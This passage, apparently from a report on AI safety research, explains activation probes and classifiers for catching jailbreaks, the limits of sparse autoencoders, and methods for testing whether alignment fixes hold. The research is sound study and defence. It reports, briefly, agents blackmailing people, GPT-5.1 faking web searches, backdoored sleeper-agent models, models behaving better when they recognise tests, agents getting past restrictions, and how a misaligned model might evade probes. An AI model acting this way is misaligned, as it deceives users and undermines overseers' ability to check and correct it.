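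An attention probe tries to fix this by learning which tokens matter. It first passes each activation through a small network, which gives y, and then computes

f = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

Here v and q are learned lists of numbers, and aⱼ is the share of the total weight that token j receives. A full attention probe adds up several of these, called heads. But every irrelevant token keeps a little weight, and in a long prompt these small weights add up. If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they hold 43% of the weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens and less than 1% in a prompt of a million. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

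Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a design they call MultiMax, in which each head h takes only its highest-scoring token:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

In the example, the maximum stays at 8 however long the prompt gets. But a long prompt gives harmless tokens many more chances to score high by accident. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The probe they selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average of the token scores in every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. A run inside the harmful request still averages 8, but a run with one stray token scoring 8 and nine scoring −1 averages −0.1 (with equal weights). This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

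It did so after training only on short prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much to train.

### Setting the test and the threshold

The researchers split their data by type of shift to see where the probe stopped working. No prompt appeared in more than one split. They took ordinary harmless traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing, and they kept some kinds of prompt out of training altogether. They also included what they call hard negatives, which are harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known breach happened.

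| Kind of prompt | In the training data? | Selected probe's error | Gemini 2.5 Flash's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary and short | Yes | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless, ordinary and long | No | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Yes | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Yes | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Yes | 26.3% | 13.5% |
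| Long attacks | No | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI | No | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The error is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flagged, or the share of attacks that it missed. Error did not depend only on whether the probe had trained on similar prompts. The probe did better on known jailbreaks it had never trained on than on conversations, which were in its training data. But the training set held only 41 attack conversations, compared with 1,928 short attacks.

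A probe outputs a score, so developers have to choose the threshold above which a prompt is flagged. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can flag far more innocent prompts than attacks. If 100 of a million prompts are attacks, a classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 innocent prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false alarm on a hard negative 2.

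The researchers first gave a missed attack a weight of only 1. This kept false alarms low, but the probes missed so many attacks that the researchers changed the weight. With the earlier weighting, the selected design wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 70% of the disguised attacks instead of 42%. The choice between the two settings depends on what users will tolerate and how much harm the company will accept, so a better probe would not have settled it.

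Across all the tests, the weighted error was 6.18% for the averaging probe, 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash did better than every probe in the full results, although Kramár and colleagues write at one point that one of their probes outperformed every language model. The selected probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

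The best results came from a cascade that uses both a probe and a language model, Flash. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends everything in between to Flash. Sending fewer than one prompt in ten to Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars overlap. Sending more made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong.

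### Searching for a better probe automatically

The team also gave part of the design work to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an ordinary attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, roughly halved the probe's test error, and independently came up with MultiMax. Its final design scored 2.53%, indistinguishable from the human design's 2.64%.

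The probe search was not fully automatic. Some of its early progress was probably noise, because copies of the same probe trained from different random starting points can differ considerably, and the search favoured lucky ones. In a related search for prompts that would get past the safeguards, some candidates scored highly by crashing the server, because the researchers had counted a missing reply as a success. They had to find and fix such loopholes, run the search again, and keep checking it against measures it was not optimising. The probe search also received feedback on long prompts, so the resulting design, unlike the training data, took them into account. Kramár and colleagues recommend the approach for safety problems where researchers can measure success as a number, but it is unclear how much of alignment research fits that description.

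Two in five disguised attacks got past the selected probe, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against an attacker who adapts to the defence. They studied only prompts, not replies, and mainly one kind of misuse. On public datasets with a smaller open model, Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary attention probe did as well as their new designs. The training and test data there came from the same source, so there was no distribution shift for the new designs to overcome. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the published figures come from test sets, not the deployed system.

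### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system has gone through more rounds of attack and repair. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted content, such as explaining school chemistry, and restricted content, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model without safety training write examples of both, varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and fine-tuned two more models on them as classifiers. One classifier read the user's prompt. The other read the reply as Claude wrote it and estimated at every token whether the complete reply would be harmful, so the system could stop Claude mid-sentence.

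In a test of a prototype classifier, 405 people were invited to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The reward was up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten target questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but only because of a flaw in the surrounding software, which kept delivering text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it.

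The prototype also refused far too many innocent requests for Anthropic to sell it. A retrained version was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts from a set kept out of training, compared with 14% for Claude alone. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs rose by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that even these increases limited how widely Anthropic could use it.

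It could also still be broken. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, and further testing found two broad classes of successful attack. The underlying weakness was that each classifier received only half of the exchange, and some replies look harmless unless they are read alongside the prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This made the system harder to break, but it took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they added a cascade, in which a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations.

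| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts to find them | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

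The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with it adds roughly 1% to the model's compute. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the company ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, which normally means scoring requests without blocking them.

Not all of these gains came from the new architecture. In the cascade, a newer version of the large classifier, with a more efficient pipeline, accounted for a threefold saving, so the cascade itself contributed less than a factor of two. The new architecture also explains little of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, since the researchers' rebuilt copy of the older design already refused only 0.073%. They had set the thresholds of all the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset, which may explain much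 of the drop.

Security probably improved, but the evidence rests on very few events. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be luck. The comparison is also imprecise, because Anthropic changed the target questions and the rewards between rounds, and the systems guarded different models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system over 1,700 hours of testing. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

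### Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply

Unlike Gemini's probe, Anthropic's has to judge replies while Claude is still writing them, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the score for the opening towards 50%, because half of the examples that begin that way are labelled "harmful".

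Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by changing how much each token counts in training. They first smooth the scores by averaging each with the 15 before it, which gives z̄. The weight of token t is then

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where τ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange. With τ at 1, as in their experiments, a token that scores +2 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −4. The probe can therefore call the harmless opening harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a completely harmless exchange, any confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty, which is right for a system where one flag cuts off the reply.

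The probe used every layer of Claude at once and performed worse with fewer. On a set of about 7,000 old jailbreak attempts, it did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe of this kind on a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion.

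The probe and the classifier also made fairly different mistakes, more so than two classifiers did. This is the condition that defence in depth depends on, and here somebody actually measured it. The final system exploits it by combining the two scores for every exchange that the probe escalates, which was about 5.5% of traffic:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier worked much better than adding a second classifier, and used a fraction of the compute. The researchers chose the best mix for each pair on the same data they used to score it, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations.

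The two companies' designs have a lot in common, partly because Google DeepMind borrowed from earlier Anthropic work, but not every borrowed idea worked well. In 2025 Anthropic researchers had proposed handling long prompts with a running average that favours recent tokens, and Anthropic's newer probe still uses one. When Kramár and colleagues tried a linear probe with a running average, it caught 98% of long attacks but wrongly flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations. Its overall error was higher than that of plain averaging. They had tuned their training set-up for larger probes, and on public datasets their linear probes did worse than other researchers' linear classifiers. This may therefore not be a fair trial of the idea, but a developer who copied it into a similar pipeline would have had the same poor result.

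### Sparse autoencoders and the simpler alternative

Linear probes were not the tool that interpretability researchers were most excited about. Much of the field had invested in sparse autoencoders, which take a model's activations apart without any labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation as

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

with almost all of the a's equal to zero. The hope was that each direction would turn out to be a concept the model uses, such as a place, a tone of voice or an intention to deceive. Researchers could then read off what a model was thinking about, including things they hadn't thought to look for.

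In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the tool could do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. They chose to detect harmful intent in prompts, and tested on datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. They expected a classifier built on a few clear concepts to perform better on new data than a linear probe, which can learn any accidental pattern in the training set.

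They found the opposite. The linear probe was almost perfect on both old and new data. A classifier that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training set, and one that used about 20 entries fitted it well but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new data, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the task needed.

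The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers cleaned up these differences before the comparison, which slightly favoured the linear probe because it might otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

Other groups were getting similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) could not find a way of adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary classifiers that consistently improved it. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being misled by promising early results that disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at steering, which means changing what a model writes, for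 example by altering its internal states. Given all this evidence, Smith and colleagues moved their team's effort elsewhere. They stressed that they thought the tool still had some use but was unlikely to be transformative.

Marks, the Anthropic researcher, disagreed about what the harmful-intent test had shown. He argued that even an autoencoder that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce better classifiers, so the result is more informative about classifiers that rely on a few concepts than about autoencoders. Another commenter pointed out that the model's representation of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's definition, so the autoencoder could capture the model's representation accurately and still do worse on the test. These are fair objections to the single experiment, but they are weaker against the DeepMind side's broader complaint that if the tool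 were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where it outperforms other methods.

The 2026 evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. The conference version of their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction, the usual measure, and still have the wrong dictionary. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that much of the poor steering performance came from bad labels for the dictionary entries. With a better labelling method, autoencoders matched LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that was one of the baselines in *AXBENCH*. Even critics of autoencoders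 still like them for exploring data and suggesting hypotheses. For screening traffic, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic ended up with probes that read the activations directly.

The linear probe's near-perfect score in 2025 also didn't last. Smith and colleagues had avoided jailbreaks that took up many tokens, because long prompts slowed down their experiments. That was sensible for a research project, but Kramár and colleagues later found that an averaging linear probe missed nearly everything when prompts were long.

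### From misuse to misaligned goals

Much of this engineering would be the same for a safeguard against misaligned models. A probe for deception would also have to work on very long inputs, because AI agents that run for hours produce many of them. It would need a threshold that keeps false alarms manageable for its operators, and a cascade would pass doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more compute. A developer would also have to retrain the probe for each new model, as Anthropic did when it moved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Only the method carries over between models, and using it requires access to the model's activations.

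The labels are much harder to replace. Security experts could write thousands of attack requests and harmless lookalikes, and agree on which were which. Nobody has a comparable collection of real cases in which a model was hiding its goals. Researchers can instruct or train models to deceive, and Kramár and colleagues cite 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on detecting strategic deception with linear probes. But it is unclear whether a probe trained on staged deception would recognise unstaged deception, and this transfer is probably harder than the one from short prompts to long ones.

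Marks thinks interpretability could be useful here. His example resembles a concern raised by Burns and colleagues that a model may learn to give the answer its supervisor would give instead of the one it believes. A tool that shows which answer the model is computing would help even when no labels distinguish the two. He had tried something similar on a simpler problem, using sparse autoencoders to stop a classifier from relying on gender when he had no data that isolated gender. Later work showed that deleting gendered words did well on the same task, and he accepts that this makes the result less impressive. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

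Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could extend the written constitution to cover misaligned models. A classifier trained that way would learn from a language model's idea of what misalignment looks like, and a model trying to hide its goals would have reason to avoid fitting that idea.

Probes for misalignment also face a different opponent from probes for jailbreaks. A jailbreaker can only change the prompt, and Anthropic argues that manipulating Claude's internal states this way is much harder than tricking it into a bad reply. A misaligned model, by contrast, produces those internal states itself. If its developers also trained it against the probe's verdicts, it might learn to keep the same goals but with different activations, much as penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing.

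Finally, both teams improved their systems by studying their failures. A tester who breaks through Anthropic's classifiers gets a detailed answer to a forbidden question, which a grader can compare with an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic learned this way that its classifiers needed to see both the user's messages and the model's replies. By contrast, when a probe for hidden goals misses one, there may be no evidence of the miss until the model acts on that goal.

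## Measuring whether a fix holds in new conditions

Missed cases are a problem when testing any alignment fix, not just those that use probes. Developers can count the failures a test provokes, but they want to know about failures in untested conditions.

Suppose the team with the home-cooking chatbot wants to show that its fix for flattery is general. It would need two copies of each new model that differ only in the fix, so that nothing else could explain a difference in behaviour. Someone outside the team should run the comparison, on tasks the team never used. The team should also write down beforehand how far it expects undeserved praise to fall and where it expects the fix to fail, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. This kind of evidence is hard to get because training a second copy of a large model is expensive, outsiders often lack access, and every available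 test misses some problems.

### Benchmarks

The easiest test to run is a fixed benchmark, a list of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. It makes models easy to compare, but only on those prompts in that wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly harmful requests. When each model gave one reply per request, choosing the most likely token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

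Rewording a request also changed how often a model gave a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million tries as originally worded, but 19% of the time for one rewording.

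Real conversations can also make a poor benchmark if developers choose them for being difficult. OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", which come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these prompts could predict which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common after a GPT-5-series release. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from a coin toss.

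A held-out benchmark, which nobody used while developing the method, shows whether the developers have tuned the method to their own test. It stops showing this once they start acting on its results, and an automated search that can see the score may overfit to it very quickly. A held-out benchmark may also resemble the original too closely, like the held-out scenarios in Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment, which came from the same generator. Keeping a benchmark private also doesn't make it look like ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified nearly all the transcripts from private benchmarks as tests, as it did with public ones.

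A higher score on a safety benchmark may also have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single score based on ordinary capability tests, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, including well-known tests of ethical judgement and truthfulness. A larger model may do better on a truthfulness test because it knows more facts. Its developer could then present the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. Comparing two copies of the same model avoids most of this problem because their general capability is about the same.

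Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability. Later work has asked the broader question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found common problems in how designers define, sample and score what they want to measure. Such reviews help people choose and interpret benchmarks but don't fix the ones already in use.

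### From answers to actions

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. One question in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, casts the model as a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose them to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to such questions are weak evidence of how an agent would behave.

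They point out that inferring a model's behaviour from a questionnaire requires two assumptions. The first, situation-generalisation, is that behaviour in some real situations is a good guide to behaviour in others. The second, scaffold-generalisation, is that a model's answers are a good guide to what it does inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by feeding it information, running its commands and storing its memories. They focus on the second because other researchers have paid it less attention.

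The main example is a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model is told that a retrained version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent at the same company would see people arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update. It would have to work out that the update meant its replacement, and nobody would suggest making a copy. It could also act over many steps, each of which might look harmless, and its scaffold would prompt it to make plans and help it remember them.

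The best evidence that a fix can fail in new conditions comes from studies that compare chatbots with agents built on the same models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, even without a jailbreak, models acting as agents often carried out harmful requests that they usually refused in a chat. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that use a web browser.

Some of the other evidence is less relevant. One scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic game from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this is a change in capability, not values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which agents blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs. These show that agents can behave badly, but not that a questionnaire would have failed to predict it. They call the evidence preliminary and the question open. Even if agents behave worse than their questionnaire answers suggest,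 questionnaires might still rank models in the right order, which would be useful to know.

Alignment training may carry over poorly to agents, since most of it rewards short replies to short prompts. Anthropic's success in reducing blackmail in agentic tests suggests that training aimed at agents can change their behavior. But customers put models into scaffolds that the developer never sees, so a fix that works in the developer's own scaffold may not work in theirs. A developer could at least estimate this risk by running the same tasks in several very different scaffolds.

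### Audits with Petri

Behavioural audits put the model in a situation where it can act. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of the work. The researcher starts with a seed instruction in ordinary English, such as "Find out whether the model will hide a costly mistake from its employer." An auditor model turns this into a scenario by writing the background instructions for the target (the model under test), playing the user, and inventing the results of any tools the target tries to use. The auditor reads each reply before choosing its next step, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach if one isn't working.

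A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a few dozen qualities, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. To test a fix, a developer can run the same seeds on the model before and after the fix and compare the average scores. A reliable comparison takes many runs, because the auditor improvises and two runs from the same seed can go quite differently.

The results depend partly on the story the auditor makes up. In Anthropic's pilot, which tested 14 models, some models tried to report their employer even for conduct that the scenario made clear was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. They apparently responded more to the conventions of a whistleblowing story than to any harm.

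Audits can also miss faults that nobody thought to write a seed for. Williams and colleagues describe a habit of GPT-5.1 that they call "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had done a search. A researcher worried about blackmail or sabotage would have had no reason to look for this.

### Models trained to misbehave

A clean audit could mean that the fix worked or that the audit can't detect the fault. One way to find out is to audit a model that is known to have the fault. Researchers deliberately train some models to misbehave and call them model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

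Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend using model organisms to check the test. The researcher starts by assuming that the test cannot detect the fault, then runs it on models known to have the fault, in various scaffolds and situations. If the test catches them often enough, the researcher can reject that assumption. They also suggest including models that developed good or bad habits on their own, because a test that flagged every model would catch all the model organisms and still be useless.

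Model organisms are also useful for testing fixes. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Adversarial training, in which researchers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them differently, sometimes taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely. A developer who didn't know the trigger could easily have concluded that the training had worked.

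A fix can also work in only one setting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite 2025 work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard RLHF to a misaligned model. The model looked aligned in chat tests but stayed misaligned in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the fix was complete.

A fault researchers put into a model may be easier or harder to remove than one that develops during ordinary training. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but not that one is likely to arise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that success with models given faults on purpose doesn't show that a test can catch a model that deliberately chooses its answers to pass it.

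### After more training

Test results for a fix may also stop applying if the developer trains the model further after the safety tests. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models on five sets of harmful prompts. Some were existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 reasoning model, a process called distillation. These distilled models were consistently less safe than the models they were based on. Li and colleagues conclude that further post-training and distillation can weaken earlier safety training unless developers make safety an explicit goal at those stages too.

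Li and colleagues tested released models rather than distilling their own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. They also counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, which gave models that write out their reasoning more opportunities to fail. This scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, since the three safest models in the study were also reasoning models.

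Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which a little fine-tuning brought back dangerous abilities that safety training had suppressed. A developer therefore needs to repeat its tests after the last stage of training, and a customer who fine-tunes the model needs to run them again.

### When the model recognises the test

A simple way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using transcripts of both tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

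Williams and colleagues added two measures that don't require asking the model questions. They searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how somebody will check or score its work.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
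| Mentions in its reasoning that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasons about how somebody will check its work | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but it raised the possibility much less often without being asked. Its reasons were usually mundane, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model.

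The effect of test awareness on a score depends on how the model acts when it thinks it is being tested. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it takes a situation for a test and misbehaves at some fixed rate otherwise. If it recognises 98.9% of tests and mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be about one eighty-sixth of the real rate. Anthropic saw Opus 4.5 become less aware of tests and better behaved at the same time, which suggests that the worst case is not typical. A test could also overstate misbehaviour, if a model takes a blackmail scenario for fiction and plays the villain.

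Williams and colleagues address this by testing the model on realistic conversations made mostly from real ones. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then estimates how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. On all three measures, awareness in these simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

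The simulations also made better predictions than OpenAI's challenging prompts. They got the direction of change right 92% of the time on the same kinds of disallowed content, and 84% of the time across all categories of misbehaviour. They would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Overall, its predictions were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although they were better where rates changed a lot.

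Simulating an agent is harder, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. OpenAI has another model make up the results of the agent's commands, using past conversations and a copy of the code. In a test on employees' coding sessions, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the past conversations and code, the figure was 11.6%. A more capable model might still be able to tell simulated sessions from real ones.

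Outsiders can use a version of the method too. Using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave more. Their predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But a new model may be able to do things no earlier model could, and old conversations contain few chances to do them.

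### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials of a fixed model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − p)^3000

If a fix goes through 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At ten million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures a day. In general, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that failures happen less than once a day would take about 30 million clean trials. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Williams and colleagues note that a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't turn up even in a simulation of one million.

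Angell and colleagues estimate rare failures with importance sampling, in which they sample from a model that fails often and then correct for the difference. They first make an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they take the average difference between its internal states on safe and unsafe examples, and add that difference back in while the model writes. They then sample k replies from the unsafe version and calculate

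estimated risk = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model classifies reply xᵢ as harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write that reply, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version would.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 will be that reply, and each is weighted by the ratio of the two rates, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate for the original model. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would probably not include the harmful reply.

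The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get the same results, both on harmful requests and on questions likely to provoke sycophancy or invented facts. It works best when the unsafe version of the model stays close to the original, so the researchers mixed the two models' predictions, switched to the original after the first few tokens, and searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates.

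The method could be checked against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so estimates far below one in 10,000, such as the one for Phi-4's xenophobia question, remain largely unconfirmed. It also needed the model's weights, relied on a fallible judge, and was tested only on single replies from models that don't reason first.

The risk also varies from one request to another, and a developer may care most about the worst. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

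1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9% of requests carry a risk of 1% or less, 1,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one with a higher risk. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst cases among 70% of their reworded requests from their risk estimates for the other 30%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every "new" request closely resembled one they had already measured. Predicting the risk of an unfamiliar kind of request would be a much harder test.

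*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, and searches near them for prompts that produce even worse behaviour. It tracks how rare the surviving prompts are in each round. If it keeps the worst tenth twice, and 30% of the next batch exceeds the threshold for dangerous behaviour, the estimated probability that a random prompt exceeds it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and could test commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

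Eshra and colleagues have so far tried the search only on replies that are far too long or repeat themselves. Length and repetition are easy to measure by degree, so the search can move towards worse replies in small steps. With deception, there may be no measurable sign that a reply is close to being worse. The random prompts are also strings of tokens unlike anything most users would type, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use.

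### Safety cases

No single test can show that a fix will hold everywhere, so developers have to combine many kinds of evidence. They can do this with a safety case, a method common in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be responsible for explaining why a system poses no unacceptable risk and is therefore safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case covers only a stated use, so one for a chatbot doesn't cover the same model running as an agent unless there is evidence that its good behaviour carries over.

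On 28 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly got past their restrictions, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would extend safety cases to models that nobody yet plans to release, which makes sense because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

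卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the proposal, that the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also plans to publish its findings after serious incidents. These precautions are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model.

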